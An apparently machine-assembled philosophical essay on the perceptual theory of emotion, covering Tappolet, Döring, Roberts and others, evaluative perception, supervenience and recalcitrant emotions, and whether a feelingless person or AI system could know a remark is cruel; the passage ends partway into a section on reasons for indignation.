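# Emotions as perceptions of value, and whether AI could perceive moral properties

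## What it would mean to perceive a value

Evaluative perception means perceiving things as having value, for example a dance as graceful, a remark as cruel, or a mountain path as dangerous. In a review of the essay collection *Evaluative Perception*, Matey reports three versions of the idea. Some philosophers think we can perceive value through the ordinary senses, some think we perceive it through emotions, and some think perceiving it requires a special kind of mental state. The emotional version is the perceptual theory of emotion, which holds that emotions are, or essentially include, perceptual experiences of value. If that theory is true, a person or machine that feels no emotions may lack one way, perhaps the only way, of finding out what is cruel, unfair or admirable.

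### The trainee and the supervisor

A trainee presents figures to her team, and they contain a mistake. Her supervisor thanks her warmly and says that it takes real courage to show people numbers that nobody has checked. The colleagues laugh, and the trainee laughs along. Ana feels a jolt of indignation and finds the remark cruel. Ben feels nothing, but he knows that the supervisor has done this to the trainee twice before and will write her assessment next week, and that she laughs when she is frightened. From this, Ben infers that the remark was cruel. A software system receives a transcript of the meeting and returns the label "cruel". Nobody has settled whether present AI systems feel anything, but in this example the system feels nothing.

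Ana, Ben and the system have all arrived at the same word, but explaining how they differ requires some terms, starting with "value". Deonna and Teroni, in *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, use it for a property that an object, event or situation can have, such as being amusing or being a loss. They set aside the everyday sense in which friendship and solidarity are values that people live by. An evaluative property makes a thing good or bad in some way. Moral properties are the evaluative properties that belong to morality, such as being cruel, unjust or wrong, whereas being dangerous is evaluative but not moral.

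Ana's indignation has intentional content, which is what a mental state represents, or how it presents the world as being. ("Intentional" here has nothing to do with plans or purposes.) Her indignation is about the remark, and it presents the remark as a wrong. The philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished these two aspects in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) follows him. The particular object of an emotion is what the emotion is about, and its formal object is the property that the person implicitly ascribes to that thing by having the emotion. The particular object of fear can be almost anything, such as a dog, an exam or a phone call, but its formal object is always danger.

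Formal objects have three roles in Deonna and Teroni's account. First, they sort emotions into types. Being sad about a death, a failed exam or a melting glacier counts as sadness because in each case the person apprehends a loss. Second, they make emotions intelligible to other people. We can understand why a gesture made someone angry once we see how he could have taken it as an offence. Third, they set a standard of correctness. An emotion fits its object when the object has the relevant property, so anger at an innocent remark is a mistake, much as it is a mistake to see a kite on an empty roof.

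For indignation, the property is a moral wrong. In *Anger and Indignation*, Drummond contrasts it with anger, which people can feel towards a car that won't start. He argues that anger is mainly directed at someone, whereas indignation is mainly about an offence and only secondarily about the offender. One of his examples is close to the trainee's case: an impertinent remark doesn't enrage its target but offends him morally, because it shows a lack of respect. But indignation would fit a rigged election as well as a nasty joke, so when Ana finds the remark *cruel*, and not merely wrong, that must depend partly on what she has understood of the scene. Drummond allows for this, since he holds that indignation always rests on some prior recognition of what somebody did to somebody. The usual term for this is the emotion's cognitive base, meaning the perception, belief, memory or imagining that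 gives the emotion its object.

Her indignation also has a felt character, meaning what it is like for her to be indignant. Drummond describes its bodily side as close to shock, with the eyes widening, the mouth opening and the body straightening, whereas in anger the body contracts. Her indignation is unpleasant, so it has negative valence. Valence belongs to the feeling and is separate from whether the feeling's object is good or bad. A colleague who dislikes the trainee might enjoy the remark, including its cruelty, and his enjoyment would have positive valence although its object is bad. Affect is the general word for felt states, including moods and emotions, that are pleasant, unpleasant, attractive or repellent. Ben's judgement has content without affect, and so does the software's label, if the label has content at all.

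### What makes the remark cruel

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, takes up the widely held view that acts have their moral properties because of their other properties. An act is wrong because it is a lie, for example, or a broken promise, or a stabbing. The non-evaluative facts that give a case its moral property are its base features. For the supervisor's cruel remark, these plausibly include his aim of making the trainee look foolish, the audience, his power over her assessment, and the distress behind her laugh.

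A correlate is a feature that often accompanies a moral property but isn't what gives the case that property. Laughter at one person's expense, a short silence afterwards and a flushed face occur in many cruel scenes and many friendly ones. The trainee's case is awkward because several of its surface features misleadingly suggest friendliness. The words are polite, the tone is warm, and the victim is laughing.

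Perceiving the base features can itself require knowledge. Audi imagines a witness who watches someone slash the tyres of a car. The witness can see the slashing but cannot tell just by looking that the car belongs to somebody else, and without that fact there is no such wrong to see. Audi also distinguishes seeing a deed that is wrong from seeing its wrongness. A dog can do the first, as when a dog under the meeting-room table hears a cruel remark without hearing its cruelty.

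Philosophers' standard term for the tie between moral properties and base features is supervenience, which means that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some base feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* explains it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement matched the first in how much he took, how he took it, the trust his customers had in him, and every consequence, it would also be wrong. In the trainee's case, if Monday's remark was cruel and the same words on Tuesday were not, something else must have differed. Perhaps the trainee had agreed to the joke by Tuesday.

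Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, gives the strong version of the claim in symbols. Let α be the family of moral properties and β the family of base properties, and read □ as "necessarily":

□(∀F in α)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in β)(Gx ∧ □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

The formula means that, necessarily, whatever has a moral property F has some base property G, possibly a very complex one, such that anything else with G must also have F. The inner □ makes the claim strong, because without it the link would hold within each possible world but could change from one world to the next. Rightness might then go with the greatest happiness in one world and with virtue in another. Väyrynen borrows an example from R. M. Hare to show why that is too weak. If St Francis was a good person, anyone exactly like him in all other respects must also be good, whether that person is actual or merely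 possible.

Even the strong claim describes only what varies with what. It does not explain the variation or identify which features matter, so people with opposed moral theories can all accept it. It also does not separate base features from correlates, because an exact duplicate of the meeting duplicates both the supervisor's aim and the flushed face. We need a further claim about dependence to say that the remark is cruel because of the aim and not the flush. Philosophers also disagree about how to describe the base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers "natural", "non-ethical" and "descriptive", finds problems with each, and uses "base" as a placeholder. Anyone who attempts a neutral description of the meeting will face a similar problem, since "mocks" is already partly evaluative.

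If cruelty supervenes on the base features, then anyone who knew all of those features, including Ben or the software, would have everything that settles whether something was cruel, even if they felt nothing. It doesn't follow that they could work out the answer from those features.

Realists hold that a cruel remark is cruel whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. Response-dependence theorists hold that its cruelty depends partly on how suitable observers would respond, as an object's redness depends partly on how it looks to normal viewers in daylight. Most of the arguments about emotion and value can be stated in either side's terms, and Deonna and Teroni say their own framework rules out only a strong subjectivism.

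### Representing, knowing and responding

Somebody who says that a system without feelings could never see the cruelty of a remark may mean that no state of the system represents cruelty, that the system cannot know the remark is cruel, or that it cannot treat the cruelty as a reason to do anything. In ordinary human cases, one of these can be true of a person without all three being true.

A state represents a wrong if it presents something as wrong, correctly or not. Drummond gives an example, although he uses it to distinguish indignation from anger. In the television series *Downton Abbey*, the Dowager Countess is indignant because her maid has criticised a doctor to his face. She is offended that a servant should voice an opinion about a social superior. Her indignation represents a wrong as plainly as Ana's does. But if servants do nothing wrong by speaking their minds, the Countess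 learned nothing from her indignation about what the maid had done.

Someone knows that the remark is cruel only if it is cruel and they have adequate grounds for thinking so. Further information can undermine those grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, which deals with perception through the ordinary senses, describes a witness who sees something good in a father hugging his child, then learns that the man has a criminal record for incest. One account is that the first look justified the witness's belief and the new fact defeats that justification. Another is that the new fact changes how the hug looks. Similarly, if Ana finds out that the trainee and the supervisor wrote the joke together, she should give up her belief that the remark was cruel, though her indignation may remain.

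Ben seems to know that the remark was cruel without feeling any indignation. This is cognitive recognition, in which someone classifies or judges a thing as having a value without any felt presentation of that value. So it seems that someone can know a thing's value on a given occasion without feeling it then. A defender of emotion can reply that Ben reasons with a concept of cruelty that he, or the people he learned it from, first acquired through feeling. We can't settle that from the scene as described, because it is a claim about Ben's history.

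People can also notice a moral reason without responding to it. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action. For example, the fact that the remark humiliates the trainee counts in favour of objecting to it. Audi cites the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite come upon an injured man and pass by on the other side of the road. He suggests that they either lacked moral perception or had it and gave way to some contrary motive. An onlooker could not tell which of these had happened.

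Good conduct doesn't prove that a person has the right response either. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, recalls that Emma Bovary sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth, and that Flaubert does not admire her for it. Arpaly holds that people earn moral praise by responding to the features that make an act right. The *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) illustrates this view with Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in the escaped slave Jim. He doesn't, and on Arpaly's view he is responding to moral reasons that his own beliefs about right and wrong leave out.

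In the meeting, Ana might keep quiet while Ben speaks up. The software might print "cruel" and then draft the supervisor's next joke if asked. Even a system whose labels were always right might only be tracking features that accompany moral reasons, without responding to the reasons themselves.

### Emotions as feelings and as judgements

The comparison between emotion and perception grew out of dissatisfaction with two other theories. From ancient Greece to the start of the twentieth century, most philosophers thought emotions were a kind of feeling. William James gave this view its best-known form in 1884. He argued that the perception of danger directly sets off changes in the body and that fear is our feeling of those changes as they occur, so we are afraid because we tremble. Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the visceral changes in fear and anger are indistinguishable, so they cannot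 distinguish the two emotions.

Later measurements are slightly more favorable to James. In figures from a 1983 study by Ekman, Levenson and Friesen, which Drummond reproduces, anger and fear each raised the heart rate by 8 beats a minute, but finger temperature rose by 0.16°C in anger and fell by 0.01°C in fear. Drummond still doubts that such responses are enough to distinguish one emotion from another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled. Even if every emotion had its own pattern of bodily responses, a worse problem would remain. If someone asks Ana why she is indignant, she can point to the remark, which may be a good or a bad justification. But nobody can justify a sensation such as the taste of chocolate. If her indignation were only a sensation of her own body, it would be hard to see how the remark could justify it.

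Judgement theories face this problem. Robert Solomon, Jerome Neu and Martha Nussbaum followed the Stoics in identifying emotions with evaluative judgements. On a common reading, my anger at you is my judgement that you have wronged me. This gives emotions content and a standard of correctness. But it implies that Ben should be indignant, since he judges that the remark was cruel, and he isn't. Deonna and Teroni similarly point out that one can judge Tokyo a dangerous place to live without being afraid of living there. They add that judging requires being able to think a proposition and commit oneself to its truth, which infants and animals probably can't do, though they seem able to feel fear.

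Recalcitrant emotions cause further difficulty for the view that emotions are judgements. These are emotions that persist although the subject judges that they do not fit their objects, like the fear of a passenger who is convinced that flying is safe. If his fear is a judgement, he believes both that flying is dangerous and that it isn't. Critics think this misdescribes his irrationality, because he is frightened but does not contradict himself.

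Defenders have responded by broadening the notion of judgement. Solomon held that the relevant judgements contain a desire, which is how they move people to act, and Nussbaum held that they are dynamic and need no language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a pyrrhic victory because once "judgement" covers so much, it is close to trivial that emotions are judgements. The criticism seems fair. Both theories lacked a state that represents its object as having a value, has a felt character, can occur in a creature without concepts, and can persist when it conflicts with what the subject believes. Broadening the word "judgement" does not supply one. Sense perception offers a model for such a state. A pencil in a glass of water, for example, still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight.

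## The perceptual theory of emotion

Defenders of the perceptual theory think emotions fit this model because they are a kind of perceptual experience. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, holds that an emotion is essentially a perceptual experience of an evaluative property. Fear of a dog is an experience of the dog as fearsome (other writers say "dangerous"), and disgust at a carcass is an experience of the carcass as disgusting. She says "perceptual experience" because "perceive" implies success. A grey cat can look black, but nobody can perceive that it is black. Likewise, someone who fears a harmless dog experiences danger but does not perceive it, because there is none.

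### The argument from analogy

The main argument for the theory starts from what emotions have in common with seeing and hearing. It runs as follows:

1. Emotions and sense experiences both have felt character.
2. Both are directed at the world, and both can get it right or wrong.
3. Neither is under our direct control.
4. Both can conflict with what we judge, and persist in spite of the judgement.
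5. A state with all of these features is a perceptual experience.
6. So emotions are perceptual experiences.

There is something it is like to be afraid, just as there is something it is like to see a field of blue poppies. An obvious objection is that some emotions go unfelt, as when a man is angry with his partner but realises it only when a friend tells him. Tappolet replies that in most such cases the person has the feeling but doesn't attend to it or recognise it as anger. Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, similarly distinguishes having a conscious state from being conscious of having it. For example, a walker's fear can fix her attention so fully on a snake that she doesn't notice she is afraid.

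Perceptions and emotions are directed at the world, which involves both being caused by things in it and being able to get them right or wrong. Red poppies cause our visual experience of them, and a dog running towards us causes our fear. Fear of a tiny harmless spider is mistaken, just as seeing red poppies as blue would be, whereas a headache cannot be mistaken about anything. Emotions about absent things, such as a soldier's fear of tomorrow's battle, are harder for the theory to explain. Poellner (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Perceptual Model of Emotion*, suggests on the theory's behalf that these depend on simpler cases. The soldier imagines facing the assault from the inside, and so imagines its fearsomeness as he would experience it there. But Poellner admits that imagination can't fully explain these emotions, since nobody feels real grief over a loss they have merely imagined.

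We can't decide to be afraid, any more than we can choose to see white snow as orange. We can calm fear by breathing slowly or anger by going for a walk, but these methods work indirectly, like closing our eyes against a bright light.

The standard visual example of a conflict between perception and belief is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, much as the nervous passenger still feels afraid while believing that flying is safe.

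The argument depends on the combination of similarities, because no single one would prove much. A headache also has a felt character and comes on without our consent, but it isn't about anything. A belief is directed at the world, and nobody can adopt one at will, but it ought to give way when the believer judges that it is false.

Tappolet adds further similarities between emotion and perception, one of which concerns degrees. She simplifies a definition by Christopher Peacocke, on which a state has analogical content if and only if there is some perceptible dimension of variation such that, for any two points on it, there can be a corresponding difference in the content. Colour experience meets this condition, and our colour concepts don't limit the shades we can see. Fear seems to meet it too, since it can grow with the danger. In an example Tappolet borrows from C. D. Broad, intense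 fear may be appropriate towards a furious bull but not towards a mildly irritated cow.

Critics are most likely to object to concluding from these similarities that emotions are perceptions, because emotions also differ from sense experience. They have no sense organ, and they need some other mental state to supply their object. Tappolet answers by defining perception liberally, as a kind of awareness of things and their qualities. She says that anyone who finds this too generous may call emotions "quasi-perceptions", so long as they agree that emotions represent evaluative properties, correctly or incorrectly, and are not judgements. This makes the theory easier to accept, but it also makes the word "perception" less important than whether emotions function as perceptions do, by making us aware of values and giving us grounds for beliefs about them.

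Poellner prefers a narrower perceptual theory, on which only some kinds of emotion are perceptual experiences of value. He finds this theory in the phenomenologists Max Scheler and Jean-Paul Sartre, and also draws on them to explain why such experiences have to be felt. On this account, to experience something as good or bad is to experience it as deserving to exist or continue, or as deserving not to. Scheler held that we sense what a thing deserves by feeling attracted or repelled. If he is right, Ana's felt disapproval is how the cruelty of the supervisor's remark appears to her.

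### Tappolet on representing value without concepts

Tappolet's version differs from a judgement theory mainly in claiming that emotions have non-conceptual content. She defines concepts as the elements of content that make inferences like the following possible. From the judgements that this cat is black and that this crow is black, we can infer that at least two animals are black, because all three judgements share the element *black*. A visual experience of a jagged blue mountain range doesn't need concepts. It resembles a picture of the range, whereas the judgement that the range is jagged and blue resembles a description. Someone who lacked the concept *jagged* could still have the experience.

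She makes the same claim about the evaluative content of emotions. A sparrow's fear of a cat represents the cat as fearsome, although the sparrow has no concept of fearsomeness. The rest of an emotion's content may be entirely conceptual. People can't fear a financial meltdown without the concept of a financial meltdown, but their fear can represent it as fearsome even if they have no concept of fearsomeness.

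The same distinction would apply to Ana's indignation. She needs concepts to understand that the supervisor's praise of the trainee is really mockery, but on Tappolet's view she needs no concept of wrongness to experience the remark as wrong. This is harder to accept than the claim about the sparrow. Tappolet notes that many theorists class indignation as a "higher cognitive" emotion, which depends on concepts that vary between cultures. She argues that such emotions may still share enough with fear to belong in the same category, but she builds her own case mainly on fear, disgust and admiration. Her examples of emotion in animals and young children are fear, anger and sadness, so they give little direct support to the claim about indignation.

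### Döring on emotion and reasons for action

Döring comes to the perceptual theory from a problem about action. If a woman judges that she ought to stop a cruel punishment, that judgement should both justify what she does and help explain why she does it. Followers of Hume hold that only desires move people, but a bare desire justifies nothing, as in the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but sees nothing good about radios being on. Followers of Kant hold that reason supplies the justification, but then they have to explain how a judgement alone could move anyone. Döring thinks emotions can both justify and motivate, because they represent the world and also have motivational force.

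Döring calls emotions affective perceptions. Suppose two friends at a zoo both consider a gorilla dangerous, but only one of them is frightened. When the calm one notices that the cage door is open, he would still say "the gorilla is dangerous", but now he feels it. Following Peter Goldie, she holds that the content of his evaluation has changed, meaning the way it presents the gorilla, and that he has not merely added a bodily sensation to the old evaluation. The example would be clearer if he had not also learned something new about his own safety.

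Her main case is an onlooker who sees someone punish a toddler harshly for dropping his ice cream. She gets from feeling to protest in several steps:

1. She feels indignant, and it seems to her that the punishment is unjust.
2. She takes this appearance at face value and judges that the punishment is unjust.
3. She believes that protesting could prevent more of the same, and that it is in her power and her responsibility to protest.
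4. She concludes that she ought to protest, and she is moved to do so.

Only the move from feeling indignant to judging the punishment unjust is free of inference. The onlooker judges it unjust as she would judge, by looking, that the cat is on the mat, without reasoning that it is probably unjust because she is indignant. Her conclusion that she ought to protest takes ordinary reasoning from several premises. So on Döring's view, an emotion makes an action rational only through a judgement that the agent accepts. Here she disagrees with Mark Johnston, who thinks that affect can make an action rational directly.

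She argues that an emotion's motivational force passes to the judgements it justifies, though some of it may be lost as the judgements get further from the emotion. Her account therefore explains motivation only when a judgement rests, directly or indirectly, on an emotion. If Ben feels nothing when he speaks up for the trainee, something else must explain his motivation, perhaps the indignation he felt on the earlier occasions.

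Döring also argues that for some values inference can't replace the feeling. Suppose a woman finds a man's irritating behaviour funny because it is so over the top, but her friend doesn't see the joke. She can point out what makes it funny, but it doesn't follow from those features that the behaviour is funny. Her friend might recognise a pattern and guess correctly that it is, but in Döring's view he still couldn't, strictly speaking, ascribe that property to it. Döring is more cautious about danger, since it is easier to infer that a gorilla with an open cage is dangerous. Cruelty may lie between humour and danger. Ben can infer it from the supervisor's aims and power, but a list of facts about tone and timing might leave him as lost as the friend who misses the joke.

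### Roberts on concerns

In his 2003 book *Emotions*, Robert C. Roberts defines an emotion as a concern-based construal. A construal is an experience of one thing in terms of another. Lacewing's *Review of Roberts, R. Emotions* gives the example of the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. When someone sees the duck, the interpretation is part of how the drawing looks, rather than something added after seeing neutral lines. In an emotion, the subject's concerns (desires, aversions, attachments and interests) shape how the object appears. For instance, a father who sees his daughter near the edge of a cliff sees the drop as a threat to her. His fear includes the claim that she could come to harm and the claim that this matters.

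Drummond quotes Roberts's description of emotion as "a kind of eye for value and the import of situations". If concerns guide this eye, it must be selective. If Ana had not cared about the trainee or about decent treatment, she would not have felt indignant, though the remark would have been just as cruel. A party loyalist's concerns can also make a fair criticism look like an insult. Roberts holds that the concern gives the object its importance, but the remark's importance to Ana is different from its cruelty to the trainee. To count as a perceptual theorist about cruelty, he must also claim, as he does, that emotions attribute qualities to the world that the world may or may not have.

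Roberts and Tappolet disagree about whether emotions have conceptual content. Kurth, Crosby and Basse (2018) point out in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* that his construals are laden with concepts, whereas her perceptual experiences have non-conceptual content. Tappolet even lists construals separately from the perceptual theory, beside the view that emotions are evaluative thoughts. She objects that construing something as fearsome is as demanding as judging it fearsome, and that someone who construes a cloud as a horse isn't tempted to ride it. The cloud example works better against bare construals than against Roberts's, because his are based on concerns and a person idly watching clouds has no concern at stake.

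They also differ over motivation. Döring holds that an emotion can motivate because it presents the world in light of the subject's concerns. Tappolet thinks emotions often motivate but don't have to. A walker can admire an alpine landscape without wanting to do anything about it. Kurth and colleagues report her discussion of Charles, who is terrified by the green slime in a horror film but stays in his seat. Metapsychology's review of Roberts's 2013 book *Emotions in the Moral Life* quotes him as saying that motivation requires desire.

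Roberts's 2003 book also allows for emotions that people have but do not feel. It holds that to feel an emotion is to construe oneself as having it, and a person can have an emotion without construing themselves that way. Lacewing objects that this leaves unclear whether an unnoticed emotion still has some felt character. Roberts came closer to Tappolet and Döring when he extended the theory to the moral life in 2013. In *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, Milona quotes a passage from that later work in which Roberts denies that affect is something additional to the emotion. Roberts writes that in fear a threat appears to us in feeling, much as a house appears to us in sight.

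### Perception as the whole of an emotion or a part of it

Milona defines perceptualism, his name for the theory, as the view that emotional experiences essentially involve affective representations of value that are non-doxastic, meaning that they aren't beliefs. This definition allows two positions. Identity perceptualism holds that an emotional experience is nothing more than such a representation, while parthood perceptualism holds that the representation is one essential part of the emotion among others.

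Suppose a hiker is afraid of a nearby bear. She evaluates it as dangerous, her body tenses, she wants to get away, and she attends closely to the bear and to escape routes. On the identity version, her fear is the felt presentation of the bear as dangerous, and the rest tends to come with it. On the parthood version, her fear might also require a tendency to avoid the bear. If the bear appeared dangerous to her in the right felt way but she had no tendency to avoid it, she would be afraid on the identity version but not on this parthood version.

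Milona finds that nearly all perceptualists hold the identity version. He knows of nobody who explicitly defends parthood, though some leave it open. This is a little surprising, because parthood is the weaker claim and is enough for many of the theory's attractions. If indignation contains a felt presentation of injustice, that part could justify a belief and help explain an action, whatever else indignation contains. Parthood also offers another way to distinguish types of emotion, since fear and anger could differ in their action tendencies as well as in the values they represent. But its defenders would face Döring's objection to theories on which an emotion is a judgement plus a feeling. She argues that listing an emotion's components doesn't explain why they belong together as a single state.

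In both versions, the perception of value is felt, whether it is the whole emotion or only part of it. Milona thinks perceptualists must accept that nobody can describe what anger is like without mentioning being wronged. He sets aside Jesse Prinz's account, in which emotions represent values by tracking them through bodily changes.

### Fear of a harmless spider

A man may be frightened by a tiny spider climbing up his arm even though he knows it is harmless. If his fear were a judgement that the spider is dangerous, he would be contradicting himself, as the nervous passenger would, even if one of the two judgements were unconscious. Tappolet accepts that the man may be irrational, but she thinks his irrationality is less acute than self-contradiction.

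Döring illustrates the difference with Moore's paradox. It would be absurd for someone to say "I know that the two lines are the same length, but I don't believe it", but they could sensibly say "I know that they are the same length, but I see one as longer". Likewise, the man with the spider can sensibly say that he knows the spider is harmless but is afraid of it, but not that he knows it is harmless and believes it is dangerous.

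Döring calls this "conflict without contradiction." The conflict is real because a person with a phobia normally relies on fear, as they rely on sight, to learn about their surroundings, and here the fear goes against their considered view. People without phobias can experience this conflict too. Döring cites Hume's example of a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles at the drop although he knows the iron will hold him.

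A man's fear of a spider can persist after he learns more about spiders, because the sight of the spider sets it off and what he learns doesn't change what he sees. Fear that depends on a belief is easier to dispel. Someone who fears that a friend was hurt in an accident will stop being afraid when she learns that he is unharmed.

A judgement theorist could say instead that fear is only the thought that something is dangerous, which a person can entertain without accepting. This removes the contradiction, but Tappolet replies that it fails to explain why fear of a harmless spider is mistaken, since merely entertaining the thought that the spider is dangerous is not a mistake. The perceptual theory can explain the mistake without the contradiction, because an experience can be inaccurate even when the person having it doesn't endorse it. But any theory on which fear can be mistaken without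 being a belief explains this case equally well, so the case counts more clearly against judgement theories than for the perceptual theory.

When an emotion conflicts with a judgement, the judgement may be the one at fault. Tappolet describes someone who feels afraid on a street at night while judging that there is nothing to fear. Her fear may be correct.

### Why the fear seems irrational

Bennett Helm used the comparison with illusion to criticise theories that separate emotions from judgements. A stick half under water looks bent to people who know it is straight, and nobody calls them irrational. The man with the spider does seem irrational, if only mildly. In Helm's view, judgement theories make the conflict between the man's fear and his judgement too severe, and their opponents fail to explain what is irrational about it. Michael Brady added that the man is rationally required to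 change either his fear or his judgement. It would make no sense to tell someone that she ought to stop seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal.

Döring replies that Helm has misdescribed the illusion. Helm says that someone who knows the lines are equal treats what she sees as a mere illusion, and so faces no conflict. Döring argues that someone can decline to affirm an appearance without dismissing its source. The viewer still trusts her eyes in general, so she does face a conflict. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why only the fear seems irrational.

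Brady's explanation appeals to attention. Fear keeps the man's attention on the spider, as if he still had to check whether it is dangerous. He has already settled that question, so by his own judgment he is wasting his attention. Tappolet objects that emotions affect attention in very different ways. Someone who feels slight disgust at a tiny bug in her salad, while judging that there is nothing disgusting about it, may look away for a moment and lose nothing by it. And if the bent-looking stick held a person's attention, we still would not call her perception irrational.

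Tappolet herself replies that emotional dispositions are plastic, meaning that surroundings and experiences shape them and can reshape them. Young rhesus monkeys, for example, seem to have an innate disposition to fear snakes, but they develop the fear only after seeing other monkeys react with fear. The man can't switch off his fear while the spider is on his arm, but he may be able to change his disposition to fear spiders through therapy or by living in different surroundings. We can't change our senses much in this way. On the principle that "ought" implies "can", it therefore makes sense to require people to improve their emotional dispositions but not their eyesight. On this view, calling the man's fear irrational means that something may be wrong with the system that produced it, and that he should do something about it.

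This explains why we might ask the man to change, but it may not explain why his fear is irrational now. Suppose he started therapy this morning and is doing everything anyone could ask of him. His fear this afternoon seems no more rational than yesterday's. Or suppose a month of exercises could cure people of the Müller-Lyer illusion. It would be odd to say that those who skipped the exercises saw the lines irrationally. Tappolet concedes that fully assessing her reply would require a better account of what rational requirements involve.

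Perceptual theorists could instead deny that the fear itself is irrational. Milona suggests a similar reply to a related objection about our habit of asking people for their reasons for being angry or sad. He says perceptualists can hold that, strictly speaking, emotions have no such reasons, though the choices and beliefs that influence them do. He thinks the conflict with how people ordinarily talk is tolerable.

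### Emotions as grounds for evaluative beliefs

If emotions are perceptual experiences of value, they should support beliefs about value much as sight supports beliefs about colour. Someone who sees poppies as blue has some justification for believing that they are blue. Her justification is immediate, because she doesn't infer the belief from other beliefs. It is also defeasible, or prima facie, because further information can remove it, for instance if she learns that she is wearing tinted glasses. Tappolet claims that emotions justify beliefs in the same way, so a person who admires a friend's achievement has immediate, prima facie justification for believing that it is admirable.

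If Ben knows that Ana is rarely indignant without cause, he can also infer from her indignation that the remark was wrong. Ana doesn't need to reason about her own reaction, because her belief is based on how the remark appears to her.

Immediate justification matters because it could support new beliefs that don't follow from what people already believe. Döring describes a reader of *Huckleberry Finn* who shares Huck's sympathy for Jim, takes that sympathy at face value, and comes to judge that slavery is inhuman. That judgement may not follow from any principle about human rights she already held, and it may lead her to better ones. Similarly, someone can learn for the first time through grief how valuable a person was to her.

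Such justification can fail in several ways. The man with the spider has evidence that it isn't dangerous, contrary to what his fear presents. In other cases the evidence only casts doubt on the emotion. Kurth and colleagues explain that Tappolet relies here on shared practices of discounting emotions. For instance, we may discount a person's shame if she is on medication that we think clouds her evaluations. Justification can also fail because the emotion rests on an unjustified belief, as when someone fears a toothless puppy because he believes, without justification, that it has sharp teeth.

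Tappolet stresses that prima facie justification is easy to come by. It has to be, because she also says that emotions misfire more often than not. She makes this remark against an account that treats emotions as reliable indicators of value, but it also raises a problem for her own view. Someone who learned that her vision was usually inaccurate could no longer trust what she saw on a particular occasion without some further reason to think it accurate. Anyone who accepts Tappolet's estimate seems to be in the same position with each new emotion, so their justification would no longer come from the emotion alone.

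A defender could answer that the failure rate surely varies across emotions. Fear of spiders may be a poor guide to danger while indignation at mockery is a good guide to wrongs. People can also make some of their emotions more reliable by reshaping their emotional dispositions. Döring leaves open when a person is entitled to take an emotion at face value.

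## How emotions differ from sense perception

If Ana says she believes the supervisor's jacket is red because she can see that it is, few people will ask for further reasons. They probably will if she offers her indignation as her reason for believing that his remark was cruel. Critics of the perceptual theory think that this and several other differences show that emotions are not perceptions, or at least that they cannot support beliefs the way perceptions do.

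Tappolet herself lists many differences between emotions and sense perception. Emotions have no sense organ, are pleasant or unpleasant, push people towards action, and change over a lifetime in ways that eyesight mostly doesn't. Her general reply is that sense experience is only the standard example of perception. Proprioception, our awareness of our own posture and movements, relies on receptors in the joints but has no proper organ. Speech perception arguably uses both hearing and sight, and has no organ of its own. So she sees no conceptual problem with a perception that lacks an organ, motivates action, or can be irrational.

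Kurth and colleagues agree that there is no contradiction here, but they think the theory needs more than consistency. The main argument for it is that emotions resemble sense experiences, so every difference weakens that argument. They also see a pattern in the differences. The content of a perception serves to inform us about things, whereas the content of a desire or intention serves to shape what we do. Because emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, motivate us, and can be irrational, they seem to Kurth and colleagues to be states for responding to the world. But a state might both inform us and shape what we do. A cook's pain, for example, arguably informs her that the pan is hot and also makes her let go of it. A difference counts decisively against the theory only if it stops emotions from presenting things as having value, or from justifying beliefs about value without inference.

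### Emotions get their objects from other mental states

To be indignant at the remark, Ana had to hear it or hear about it, and understand that the praise was mockery. Her indignation needs this cognitive base, whereas sight doesn't seem to need one. Whiting (2012) claims in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?* that other mental states normally cause emotions but never cause visual or auditory experiences. A red object causes the experience of a red object, and even a hallucination comes from something like a malfunction in the perceptual mechanism.

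What people hear can depend on what they see. In a cinema, the voice seems to come from the actor's mouth because the audience sees his lips move, although the loudspeakers are somewhere else. Nobody concludes from this that the audience isn't really hearing the voice.

This dependence causes more trouble for justification. Kurth and colleagues point out that sight justifies a belief about a box on a table partly because it gives the viewer direct access to the box. Fear gives access to a dog only through seeing, hearing or imagining it, so it is unclear how fear could justify beliefs in the same way. As they read Tappolet, she answers that only part of an emotion's content is indirect. Someone who sees a dog and fears it depends on sight to perceive the dog, but perceives its fearsomeness directly through fear.

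Kurth and colleagues then ask what explains this division. Roberts could say that a person frightened by a dog uses evaluative concepts to construe its sharp teeth and aggressive posture as dangerous. Tappolet can't say this, because she holds that the evaluative content is non-conceptual. She might appeal to supervenience, since the dog's fearsomeness depends on its teeth, its temper and its other features. Kurth and colleagues doubt that this would help. Supervenience relates the dog's properties to one another, but it doesn't explain how a frightened person becomes aware of one property by being aware of the others.

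In the meeting, Ana can't learn anything from her indignation about who did what to whom that she hasn't already taken in. If she had missed the fear in the trainee's laugh, the remark might have struck her as a clumsy joke. But she might still learn from her indignation that what he did was wrong, and the fact that the emotion has a cognitive base doesn't rule that out. Tappolet concedes that emotions are less directly open to the world than the senses. This makes them an unusual kind of perception, with an unexplained step in the middle, but it doesn't refute the theory.

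### Reasons for being indignant

We seem to be able to justify our emotions with reasons, but not our sense experiences. When people ask Ana why she is indignant, they expect an answer that justifies her indignation. "Because I slept badly" might explain it but wouldn't justify it, while "Because he humiliated her in front of the whole team" does both. If they asked why she sees the jacket as red, she could only explain, by mentioning the lighting or her eyes. Kevin Mulligan, Michael Brady and Hichem Naar have all used this contrast to argue against the perceptual theory.

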